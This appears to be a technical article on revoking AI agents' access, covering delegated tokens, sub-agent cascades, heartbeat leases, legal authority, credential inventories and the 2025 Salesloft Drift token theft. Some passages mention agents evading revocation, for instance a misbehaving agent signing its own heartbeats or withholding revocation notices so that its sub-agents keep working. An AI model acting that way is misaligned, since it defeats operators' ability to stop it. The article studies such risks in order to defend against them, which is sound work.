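Before giving an agent access, the operator should check whether each service that can delay the agent's work can refuse jobs from a revoked agent, list unfinished jobs and confirm how each one ended. If a service can't do any of these things, the agent shouldn't use it directly for actions that are hard to undo. The operator could instead hold the midnight email in a queue it controls until the email is due, and send it only if the agent still has permission.

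### Repairing effects that have already happened

None of these mechanisms reverses an effect that has already occurred. Zhu and Wang treat compensation, an action that makes up for an earlier effect, as separate work that needs its own permission. The mail agent no longer has access, so a person or another program has to do that work.

Before staff repair any records, they should set the database to reject the mail agent's old requests. Otherwise, if they restore a customer's old address at 10:30 and a retry of a 10:05 request succeeds at 10:40, the retry will bring back the wrong address. If the database can't reject old requests, staff should check the repaired records again after the last possible retry.

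Restoring every old value automatically could also destroy valid changes. A customer might have noticed the wrong address at 10:20 and corrected it. The repair program should restore the old address only if the record still contains the value that the agent wrote, and refer the other cases to a person. It therefore needs a log of the values before and after each change.

Other effects can only be offset. Staff can refund a payment or send a correction after a mistaken email, but they can't undo what the recipient learned from the first message. Khan points out that an action with several phases can also stop halfway. If a shop has authorised a card payment and the gate then blocks collection of the money, the authorisation remains in place, and someone has to cancel it so that the customer can use the money.

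## Sub-agents and delegated authority

Agents often delegate part of their work, and the authority to do it, to other agents. Each of these sub-agents can have its own token, so an operator who revokes an agent's access must also revoke the authority that agent delegated, without stopping any sub-agent that also works for someone else.

### How one grant becomes many

An agent can simply hand its own token to a sub-agent. Revocation is then easy, because there is only one token to cancel, but the sub-agent gets all of the parent's permissions and resource servers can't tell the two apart. The alternative is to exchange the token for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard request for this. Suppose the mail agent asks a letter agent to order confirmation letters from a printing company:

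1. The mail agent gives the letter agent an access token.
2. The letter agent sends this token to the authorization server, usually with a second token that proves its own identity, and names the printing company's service as the place where it will use the result.
3. The authorization server checks the tokens and decides whether to allow the delegation.
4. It issues a new token, which may carry fewer permissions. The token can list both the office worker and the letter agent, so the printing company knows who is acting for whom.

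After that, the two tokens are largely independent. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether revoking the original token also revokes the new one. The authorization server may also give the letter agent a refresh token, so the agent can keep working after the original credential is no longer valid. If the operator then revokes only the mail agent's tokens, the letter agent's access has no fixed end.

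Exchanges can lengthen the residual window even without refresh tokens. Suppose each new token lasts ten minutes, and the server exchanges any unexpired token without checking for revocation. The mail agent renews its token just before the operator revokes its access at 10:06. The letter agent exchanges that token just before 10:16, and a print agent exchanges the letter agent's token just before 10:26. The print agent has access until 10:36, half an hour after the revocation.

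*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets a rule that prevents this. A sub-agent's grant may not exceed its parent's permissions, scope, remaining budget or end time, so every token in the example would expire by 10:16. When a parent creates several sub-agents at once, their combined budgets must also fit within its own, so a mail agent with 50 calls left couldn't give 50 to each of three sub-agents.

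### Revoking one agent in a delegation graph

The grants in the running example form a small graph, in which each arrow is one grant of authority:

```
office worker   --> mail agent    --> address checker
                    mail agent    --> letter agent
finance manager --> billing agent --> letter agent
                                      letter agent --> print agent
```

In the graph, people and agents are nodes, and grants are edges. The printing company runs the print agent, and the office runs the other agents.

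At 10:06 the operator revokes the mail agent's access. The address checker should lose its access too, because all its authority came from the mail agent. The letter agent should stop working for the mail agent but can keep ordering letters for the billing agent. The print agent can also continue, because it still has authority from the finance manager through the billing and letter agents.

If the operator cancels only the mail agent's own tokens, the address checker can keep reading customer records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this failure, in which sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned" after someone terminates their supervisor. Sub-agents can also increase the damage. If the mail agent and the three agents below it each make two calls a second, ten minutes of leftover access allows 4,800 calls, compared with 1,200 for the mail agent alone.

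### Reaching the sub-agents

The authorization server can put an identifier for the original grant into every token that descends from it. To revoke all of these tokens, the operator adds the identifier to the revocation registry, and every server that checks the registry refuses them. A design from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets an operator revoke a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or all tokens in a delegation chain. This method works even if a sub-agent is offline, because the servers that receive its calls do the checking. A server that loses contact with the registry has to fail open or fail closed. The letter agent needs separate tokens for its two branches, or revoking the mail agent's grant would also stop the invoices.

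The server can also check every grant between the caller and the person who first gave permission. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that each token refer to its parent, so a service can follow the chain. The delay grows with the length of the chain. The mail agent's branch has three grants between the office worker and the print agent, so if each lookup takes 100 milliseconds, every call waits 300 milliseconds. An agent that makes two calls a second, waiting for each to finish, would slow to about 1.25 calls a second. If the token already lists all its ancestors, the server can look them up at the same time and wait only for the slowest lookup.

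Ratify, a small project, uses a separate revocation list from each grantor, and every list in a chain must be available and current. If the server fails closed, one offline list blocks every agent below that grantor in the chain. If each of three lists is independently available 99.9% of the time, at least one is unavailable for about 130 minutes a month, three times as long as a single list.

Subramanian and Sengupta also mention cryptographic accumulators, which let a server check a token against one short published value that covers all valid tokens. The check fails if the issuer has removed any token in the chain. They consider the cryptography complex to manage.

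With cascading notices, each agent or server that learns of a revocation passes it to the next level. This is quick when every link works, but everything below a broken link keeps its access until its tokens expire. If the letter agent is offline when the notice arrives, the print agent may never receive it. A compromised agent could also withhold the notice. Having the authorization server notify every gateway directly, using the pushed events described earlier, is safer than relying on agents to relay the notice. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also recommends that each grant record an expiry time and the longest acceptable delay in delivering a revocation, because disconnected tasks can't receive one immediately.

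### Leases that each parent must renew

Under a lease, a sub-agent loses its access unless its parent keeps renewing that access. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that each parent sign a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. The sub-agent includes the latest heartbeat whenever it proves its identity. The resource server checks the signature against a stored key and refuses heartbeats more than 30 seconds old.

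When the parent stops signing, its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, plus any difference between the clocks. Before then, each could make up to 80 calls at the mail agent's pace. No revocation message has to arrive, so this works even if the resource server is cut off from the rest of the network. If the link between a parent and its sub-agent fails, the sub-agent loses access within the same time, even though nobody has revoked it. Brief faults should rarely cause this. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats caused 0.15% of legitimate attempts to be refused.

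Deochake also tested the method with five agents running GPT-4o mini and calling tools continuously. After their parent stopped, agents with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for nearly an hour. Agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement by comparing a 40-second window with one-hour tokens. The improvement would be 15-fold compared with the mail agent's ten-minute tokens.

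The method relies on the parent's heartbeats stopping. A misbehaving mail agent that signs its own heartbeats can keep its sub-agents working, so a separate service controlled by the operator should sign them. Sub-agents could also misuse signing, because Deochake's algorithm checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat. A rogue letter agent could continue signing for the print agent after losing its own authority. Requiring a heartbeat from every ancestor would prevent this, but the server would have to check more signatures in longer chains.

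### Agents with a second authorization

The system can keep the letter agent working for the billing agent only if it records who granted each permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a table of current permissions isn't enough.

Two companies can have identical permission tables, each allowing a letter agent to order letters, but need different outcomes when they revoke the mail agent's access. The letter agent must stop if its permission came only through the mail agent, but it may continue if the finance manager also granted the permission directly.

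Ten agents can have more than 35 trillion different sets of grants that all give the same agents access today but lead to different access decisions after some later revocation. Under the rules Choi and colleagues use, a system can tell these sets apart by storing one bit for each possible grant, or only about 100 bits for ten agents and one permission.

Four language models were also tested on these decisions, each with 16 pairs of cases that looked the same but needed opposite answers. Given a short extract from the history, the models got both answers right in at most 2 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extracts could leave out the grants that mattered, so the poor scores partly reflect missing information. The authorization server should work out who keeps access, so that agents don't have to reconstruct it from memory.

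If the letter agent keeps running, it might also continue the mail agent's work simply because its own identity is still valid, a risk Zhu and Wang call laundering. In their protocol, each piece of work is tied to a particular authorization. If that authorization is revoked, the work can continue only by switching, in one indivisible step, to another authorization that is sufficient by itself. Work on a confirmation letter, for example, could not switch to the billing agent's authorization if that covers only invoices.

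### VERA's rule for revoking one grant

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for which agents should lose access when someone withdraws a single grant:

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

*G* is the graph, *e* is the withdrawn grant, and reach(*G*) is the set of all agents reachable from an original source of authority, such as the office worker, by following valid grants. The backslash means "leave out". The rule therefore selects the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but not after it, so an agent loses access only if every path to it used the withdrawn grant.

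| Withdrawn grant | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|
| Office worker to mail agent | Mail agent, address checker |
| Mail agent to letter agent | None |
| Both grants to the letter agent | Letter agent, print agent |

The last row shows why a server must process simultaneous withdrawals together. Withdrawing either grant to the letter agent on its own cuts off nobody, so a server that calculated the two results separately and combined them would leave both agents running. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 combinations of withdrawals on random graphs.

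For their main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, one of the agent frameworks from the previous section, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents. The researchers then compared VERA's rule with simpler methods on 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant:

| Agents that the method cuts off | Exactly right | Main error |
|---|---|---|
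| Those that VERA's rule selects | 100% | None |
| The recipient and everything below it | 35.7% | Cut off all 320 shared agents in a selected set of cases |
| Only those the revoking organisation can see | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed organisations |

VERA's perfect score was expected, because its own rule defined the right answer. The useful result is how often the simpler methods differ from it. The size of that difference depends on the workflows the researchers chose, and repeating each one 20 times added no new graph shapes. The researchers also examined the code of 28 independently written LangGraph applications. In the 18 graphs suitable for the test, cutting off everything below a withdrawn grant gave the wrong result for 54.9% of grants. These graphs show how the programs pass work around, not actual revocations, but they suggest that shared agents are common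 enough to matter.

VERA also lets an organisation check a revocation's result without asking a central server. The sender supplies an unbroken path of signed grants for each agent that keeps access, and a signed list of all accepted grants for each agent that loses it. The list prevents a sender from hiding a surviving grant to make an agent appear cut off, and the verifier rejected all 40 attempts to do so. For a graph of 2,000 agents, computing the rule took about 2 milliseconds and checking the proof took 464 milliseconds. A gateway does this once per revocation, not on every call.

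The rule assumes that one surviving grant is enough. If company policy requires both the office worker and the finance manager to approve letters, withdrawing either approval should stop the letter agent. Zhu and Wang's protocol covers both policies by recording every minimal set of original authorizations that would suffice. VERA also doesn't deliver revocations, so a gateway can apply the rule correctly to an outdated graph and still let the address checker through.

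### Whether to cascade and which grants survive

Database researchers faced the same choices long before AI agents. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, which Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain and criticise:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the named agent loses access | Global: agents that it authorised lose access too |
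| Dominance | Weak: grants from others survive | Strong: the revocation overrides other grants |
| Resilience | Delete: someone can grant access again | Negative: a block overrides new grants until someone lifts it |

The three choices combine to give eight kinds of revocation, and the right one depends on the reason for revoking. When an employee moves to another job, the permissions they gave to others can usually stay, so a local revocation is appropriate. If the employee abused their power, those permissions should be revoked too. VERA's rule roughly corresponds to a weak, global deletion, which suits the mail agent if its task is over.

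If a thief has copied the letter agent's key, the operator needs a strong, global and negative revocation. Otherwise, the billing agent's grant would preserve the thief's access, or the billing agent might detect the failure and issue a new grant within seconds. In the original scheme, a strong revocation overrides only grantors whose own rights depend on the person revoking. The office worker therefore couldn't override the finance manager's branch, and someone with authority over both would have to do it.

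Cramer and Casini found that the order of events can change the result in undesirable ways. Suppose an administrator has authorised both the mail agent and the letter agent, and then performs a strong, global deletion of the mail agent's rights. If the mail agent has just granted the same right to the letter agent, the letter agent loses all its access, including what the administrator granted, but it would have kept that access if the deletion had come a moment earlier. Agents can delegate many times a minute, so this timing problem is more likely with them than with people.

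Another objection to strong deletions is that they remove other people's grants without keeping a record of them. If the person who deleted them later turns out to be untrustworthy, someone has to recreate the lost grants. A block leaves the grants in place, so an operator can lift it after a false alarm and restore the earlier permissions.

### The draft for revoking agents by name

Under the OAuth revocation standard, each request cancels one token. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a request that names an agent instead. The operator must give a reason and a cascade depth, where 0 means only this agent and -1 means its sub-agents at every level. The request can also suspend access for a set number of seconds or remove only some permissions. The reply lists the agents affected, the number of tokens revoked and any failures, whereas the existing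 standard returns only a success code.

The cascade depth counts levels and doesn't account for other grants. Revoking the mail agent with a depth of -1 could stop the shared letter agent, while a depth of 0 leaves the address checker running. Chen and Su don't define how the server discovers sub-agents or how it should handle an agent with two parents. A server could apply VERA's rule here, but the draft doesn't require it.

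Another weakness in the example of a failed request is that the error is the same whether the agent doesn't exist or has already been revoked. If the reply to a successful request gets lost and the operator tries again, they can't tell from the second reply whether the agent has lost its access or they mistyped its name.

Operators can't rely on finding this feature in products. The draft was an individual proposal with no formal standing, its security section contains only "TBD", and the April version expired on 29 October 2026. In August, the lead author and others updated a related document, *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyses what OAuth lacks for agents. It is informational, so it doesn't replace the expired proposal.

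### Agents in other organisations

The printing company has its own authorization server, which the office can't control. If the print agent exchanged the letter agent's token for one from that server, revoking the original at the office may have no effect on the new token. The office can send a revocation event, but the printing company doesn't have to act on it under the event standards. Parecki's proposed request for revoking all of a user's tokens might not help either, because the print agent may use the printing company's identity.

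The office also may not know the whole graph. If the printing company's agent passes addresses to a delivery company's agent, the office has no record of that grant. The office can revoke only the grant it made, and depends on the printing company to stop any agents further down the chain.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each agent confirm its authority at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. An instruction from another agent shouldn't count as proof of authority. To apply this, the printing company could check each job with the office's authorization server just before printing it. This would stop revoked jobs that haven't begun, but like any live lookup, it depends on the server being available.

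The two companies' contract should set a deadline for acting on a revocation and state whether the printing company may pass work to others.

### When an agent's authority ends in law

Revoking an agent's access doesn't settle who is responsible for what it has done afterwards. Suppose the office revokes the mail agent's authority at 10:06, and the printing company accepts an order from it at 10:07. Under the common-law doctrine of apparent authority, a business can remain bound by a human agent's actions after withdrawing the agent's authority if the other party reasonably believes the authority continues. The printing company might therefore expect payment if nobody had told it about the revocation.

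The law is unsettled on how far this rule applies to AI agents, but a business is unlikely to escape responsibility just by blaming its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would give each agent an entry in a legal registry, linking it to a responsible person or organisation. Before each action, software would check the machine-readable legal documents that set out the agent's authority. Revoking the agent's entry would end its authority and invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Other organisations' software would then refuse those credentials. If an agent copied itself, each copy would need its own entry under the original, so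 that a revocation can apply to it too.

AULA would also record the interval between the end of the agent's legal authority and the moment it stopped. In the example, the record could show that the office acted at 10:06 and the printing company's system received the revocation at 10:08. This would give a court or the two companies a reliable sequence of events, though it wouldn't establish who should pay for the 10:07 order.

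The proposal depends on wide adoption. If the printing company doesn't use AULA, the office's registry can't make it refuse the order. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and list testing as future work. Until such a system exists, a contract can state when a revocation takes effect between the parties, for example 30 seconds after the printing company's server receives the notice, and who pays for orders accepted before then.

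## Credentials the central system does not hold

An authorization server can revoke only the tokens it issued, and a gateway can refuse only the calls that pass through it. Agents often have other credentials. Suppose the operator revokes the mail agent's access and every gateway confirms the change. The agent may still have a fixed key for a postcode service, a copy of that key in a nightly job, the office worker's password for a courier's website, and access that the worker approved within a chat service. Someone has to find and withdraw each one separately.

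| What survives | Who can revoke it | How | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed API key | An administrator of the company's account at the service | Delete the key in the service's settings | Every program that uses the key |
| Copy on a laptop or job runner | The same administrator | Delete the key at the service, since erasing one copy leaves the others | Every job that has a copy |
| A person's own login | The person, or whoever manages their account | Change the password, end all sessions and delete personal keys | The person's own work and their other agents |
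| Connection approved in another company's service | The user who approved it, or an administrator there | Revoke that connection or the whole application | One user's connection, or everyone's |
| Unregistered agent | Whoever manages the platform it runs on | Find it, disable it and revoke what it used | Unknown, because nobody recorded what depends on it |

### Fixed keys and their copies

An API key is a secret string that a service accepts as proof of identity. Many keys have no expiry date, and the service checks them against its own records without contacting the company's authorization server. The mail agent can make 172,800 calls a day with the postcode service's key until someone deletes it.

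*How to revoke AI agent access in one place* (Dodds, 2026) describes how keys spread through a software team. One agent's configuration file contains a GitHub token, a settings file contains a Stripe key, a second agent has a token for an error-tracking service, and a Slack token has ended up in a chat transcript. Each provider has its own settings page for revoking keys, and nobody has a complete list. Dodds wrote it for Kody, a product that stores agents' credentials, but the problem doesn't depend on the product.

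The number of different keys matters more than the number of copies, because deleting a key at the service disables every copy, including any in backups. Wiping the worker's laptop doesn't affect a copy on a job runner (a machine that carries out scheduled tasks). The operator should therefore delete the key first and look for copies afterwards.

Shared keys make revocation harder. If two agents use the same GitHub token, revoking it stops both, and Dodds observes that people then hesitate to revoke it during an incident. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026) describes the same problem with service accounts, which are logins for programs. Developers often give an agent a broad, long-lived account that other automated work also uses, so nobody can cut off the agent without disrupting that work.

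An operator can avoid the interruption by creating a second key, moving the healthy agents to it, and then deleting the first. But if five agents share the postcode key and moving each of the other four takes ten minutes, the mail agent keeps its access for 40 minutes, long enough to make 4,800 calls. If the mail agent is doing damage, it is better to delete the key immediately and leave the other agents without postcodes until they have the new one.

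### Borrowed logins

Employees can now build agents inside the software they already use, such as a sales database or a project tracker. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports on data that the company Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems. Some platforms give each agent its own account, but often the agent uses the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built it, or a connection that a team shares. An agent that uses a sales manager's credentials can reach whatever the manager can.

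The least disruptive way to stop such an agent is to disable it on its platform. If it may have a copy of the employee's password or key, someone also has to change the password, end the employee's sessions and delete the key. The employee can't work while this happens, and any other agents that use the same login stop too.

Borrowed logins also make the damage harder to repair, because the logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name. If the office worker and the mail agent both changed addresses that morning, staff would have to compare every change with the customers' emails to find the wrong ones. Markovic adds that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles. A worker who moves from customer service to marketing could leave behind an agent that still edits customer records.

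### Connections approved inside another company's service

When an employee clicks "allow" in an AI tool, the tool can get an OAuth grant to read the employee's email or files at another provider. The data then travels directly between the two providers' systems, bypassing the employer's gateway. Nudge Security found at least one connection to Anthropic's products in 74% of organisations and to OpenAI's in 67%. According to Markovic, these grants last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

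Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes two ways to cut off access at the service an agent connects to, in this case Elastic's Agent Builder, which offers tools to outside agents. An administrator can end one user's connection or revoke the outside application for everyone. The user can immediately approve an ended connection again, so ending one connection won't contain a compromised application. Revoking the application ends all its connections, and users then need a different registered application to reconnect.

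Elastic also warns that removing a user from the company's identity provider does not automatically revoke the user's connections. A departing employee's agent could still have access to Elastic after the company disables the employee's account, so staff who handle departures need to revoke these connections by hand.

### Agents nobody registered

Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own administration console. Okta describes teams that deploy agents on an Amazon platform without registering them with the company's identity provider. These agents' tokens identify a machine but not the person responsible for it.

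An operator who notices strange calls from an unknown agent can check the records of the service receiving them, which should show which key or grant the calls use. An administrator can revoke that credential there without knowing who built the agent, but nobody can predict what else will stop working. If the agent is doing no visible harm, suspending the credential briefly is safer than deleting it, and the people who depend on the agent will probably complain and reveal who owns it.

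### What surveys show about practice

For a study by the company NewCore, the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders in November 2026 about their control over AI agents. Two in three couldn't cut off an agent in a single move, according to *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026). Zorz paraphrases the question, and respondents may have understood "a single move" differently. Some may have counted disabling an account in one console, even if the agent's tokens would keep working for an hour.

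The remaining third may also be too optimistic, because a leader can't count the steps needed to stop an agent they don't know about. Most respondents who felt sure of their controls said they could list every agent at their company, yet six in ten of the same group had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year (NewCore, 2026).

The other answers help explain why one step is rarely enough. Most of the companies let agents sign in with the credentials of the person they work for. Most also run three or more sign-in methods, so one agent can appear under a different identity in each system. Only a third limit an agent's permissions to its current task.

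Companies with a named owner for each agent were nearly three times as likely to be able to cut off an agent in a single step. Zorz cautions that the survey can't show which came first. Naming owners may make revocation easier, but a company with a well-run identity system would probably have both named owners and single-step revocation anyway.

Other surveys cover related problems:

- **Ownership and response.** In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15% of respondents reported that more than three-quarters of their agents had defined owners. For 58%, detecting and responding to an incident took five hours or longer, enough time for the mail agent to make 36,000 calls.
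- **Visibility.** The security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and 23% reported full visibility of their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Rubrik's report considers even this figure too high.
- **Spending.** Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that 21% of businesses in VentureBeat's research couldn't stop such spending in real time. A company can have a spending limit without being able to revoke access, and the reverse.
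- **Monitoring and recovery.** The consultancy EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

Rubrik and Nudge Security sell security products, so they benefit from publicising such gaps. Nudge Security's figures are more reliable on the number of agents because they come from observed systems rather than opinions, but its customers may not be typical companies.

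### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift use customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen copies of these tokens to take data from hundreds of companies.

Google's account is by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Salesloft published its notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, and Salesforce posted updates in Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025). Together with an account by one of the victims, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), they give this sequence:

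| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder gets into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads code |
| By 8 August | The intruder enters Drift's AWS systems and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
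| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google announces that it has revoked the tokens of Drift's email product, and Salesforce disables all Salesloft connections |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's other products |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

The companies discovered the theft eleven or twelve days after it began. In its first notice, Salesloft said it had detected a problem that day and had already revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* dates the notice to 19 August, while Cybersecurity Dive and Cloudflare date it to 20 August. Salesforce credits its own security team with detecting the unusual activity.

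Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped once the companies revoked the tokens. But Larsen and colleagues date the last known misuse to 18 August, two days before the revocation, so the intruder may already have finished.

### Who revoked what

The first revocation covered only the Salesforce connection, because Salesloft believed customers without it were safe. Google then found that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email product. Eight days after the Salesforce revocation, Google revoked those tokens itself and disabled the connection between Google Workspace and Drift. Elastic, a Drift customer, had received no notice that it was affected. It investigated and found that its Salesforce records were untouched, but the email connection had exposed one account.

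Salesforce cut off Drift's access from its own side at 04:09 UTC on 28 August (still 27 August in California, the date given in Salesforce's *Security Advisories*). Later on 28 August, it cut off every other Salesloft product too, although Salesloft reported no evidence of misuse in those products. Their customers' records did not update between the two services for ten days, and staff then had to reconcile them.

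A platform can quickly disable an app for all its customers because it doesn't have to find each customer's tokens, but this also cuts off customers the intruder never reached. Salesforce disabled an app called Klue Battlecards for all customers in June 2026 after detecting unusual activity, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

Salesloft centrally invalidated the affected tokens for the remaining OAuth connections by replacing its own client keys. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, so they had to revoke the old key in each service and give Drift a new one.

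Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce referred to a "small number" of customers. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because Google counted organisations that might have been affected and Salesforce gave no figure. Cloudflare also put the number in the hundreds, but none of these companies published a confirmed total.

### Secrets inside the stolen data

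The intruder's main aim was to find more credentials. Larsen and colleagues report that the intruder searched the stolen data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Revoking Drift's tokens had no effect on any of these. Each company had to search its own records and replace each credential it found separately. Google recommended TruffleHog for the search, which Cloudflare saw the intruder use on 9 August.

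At Cloudflare, the intruder first signed in on 12 August and spent several days studying the records. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 202 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it. Limiting access tokens to ten minutes would not have prevented the export, because a single token would have lasted long enough to complete it.

Customers had sometimes pasted keys and passwords into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It also disconnected all outside services from its Salesforce account and reconnected them with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly. It told affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export, and urged them to replace any credentials they had shared in support requests.

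### A named owner and a separate identity

An inventory lets an operator find these credentials before an incident. For each agent, it should name an owner and list every credential, including those the authorization server didn't issue. The mail agent's entry might include:

| Credential | Where to revoke it | Who else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Three OAuth tokens | The office's authorization server | Nobody |
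| Postcode key | The postcode company's settings page | The billing agent |
| Courier login | The courier's website | The office worker |
| Chat connection | The chat service's administration page | Nobody |

With this list, the operator would know at 10:06 that four revocations are necessary, and that two of them will interrupt someone else.

NewCore's chief executive told Zorz that an inventory kept in a spreadsheet is out of date the day an agent's owner leaves, and recommended recording the owner on the agent's identity at the identity provider. The suggested rule is "no owner, no credential". An authorization server can enforce this rule for the tokens it issues, but it can't stop an employee from creating a key on the postcode company's website. Staff therefore need to regularly compare the inventory with the keys and grants that each service lists, and investigate any that don't match.

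If each agent has its own identity instead of sharing keys, the operator can revoke one agent without stopping the others, and the logs show which agent acted. However, this requires more credentials. Ten agents that use five services need only five keys if they share one per service, but 50 if each agent has its own. Some services may also allow only one key per account, in which case the agents can't have separate keys.

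### A broker that holds the credentials

A credential broker keeps the keys itself and uses them on the agents' behalf. If the mail agent wants to check a postcode:

1. The agent signs in to the broker with its own identity and sends the request without a key.
2. The broker checks that the agent may use the postcode service.
3. The broker adds the key and sends the request on.
4. The postcode service replies, and the broker passes the answer back.

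The operator stops the mail agent by revoking its access to the broker. The billing agent can keep using the same postcode key, which doesn't need to be replaced because the mail agent never had it. Kody works this way, and Okta's gateway similarly adds a short-lived secret to each call just before forwarding it.

Old copies of a key still work after a company moves it into a broker. Dodds acknowledges that the method depends on deleting them. Creating a new key for the broker and revoking the old one at the service is safer, because revoking it also disables any copies that staff have forgotten.

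A broker can also allow access in more than one way. Kody has separate controls for agents' connections, for the tokens that scripts use, and for the stored credentials. If the mail agent's nightly job has its own script token, revoking the agent's connection won't stop the job, so the operator has to revoke that token too.

### The broker as a target and a point of failure

Drift was in effect a broker, because it held the tokens it used to act for its customers. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. If a company moves 50 keys from employees' laptops into a broker, a thief gains less by stealing from any one laptop but far more by breaking into the broker.

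If a thief copies the keys out of the broker, revoking agents there does not stop the thief, who can call each service directly. Staff then have to replace all 50 keys at the services that issued them. They need a copy of the inventory outside the broker, since the broker may be offline or under the thief's control.

Services can make copied keys less useful by accepting them only from the broker's network addresses. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat any other use of a Drift token as suspect. The intruder worked from rented servers and the Tor anonymity network, so a service that enforced the list would have refused those calls. It would still accept calls from an intruder inside the broker's own systems. Replacing keys weekly, as Cloudflare now does, means a stolen copy works for at most seven days,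 but the mail agent could make about 1.2 million calls in that time.

An outage at the broker stops every agent that relies on it. While Drift was offline for eleven days in September 2025, its chat agent disappeared from customers' websites. A company could keep spare keys that let its agents bypass the broker, but those keys would bring back the access that the broker was supposed to control. Using separate brokers for different kinds of work is better. If one broker holds the keys for payments and another holds those for email and calendars, a theft or an outage at one doesn't affect the other.
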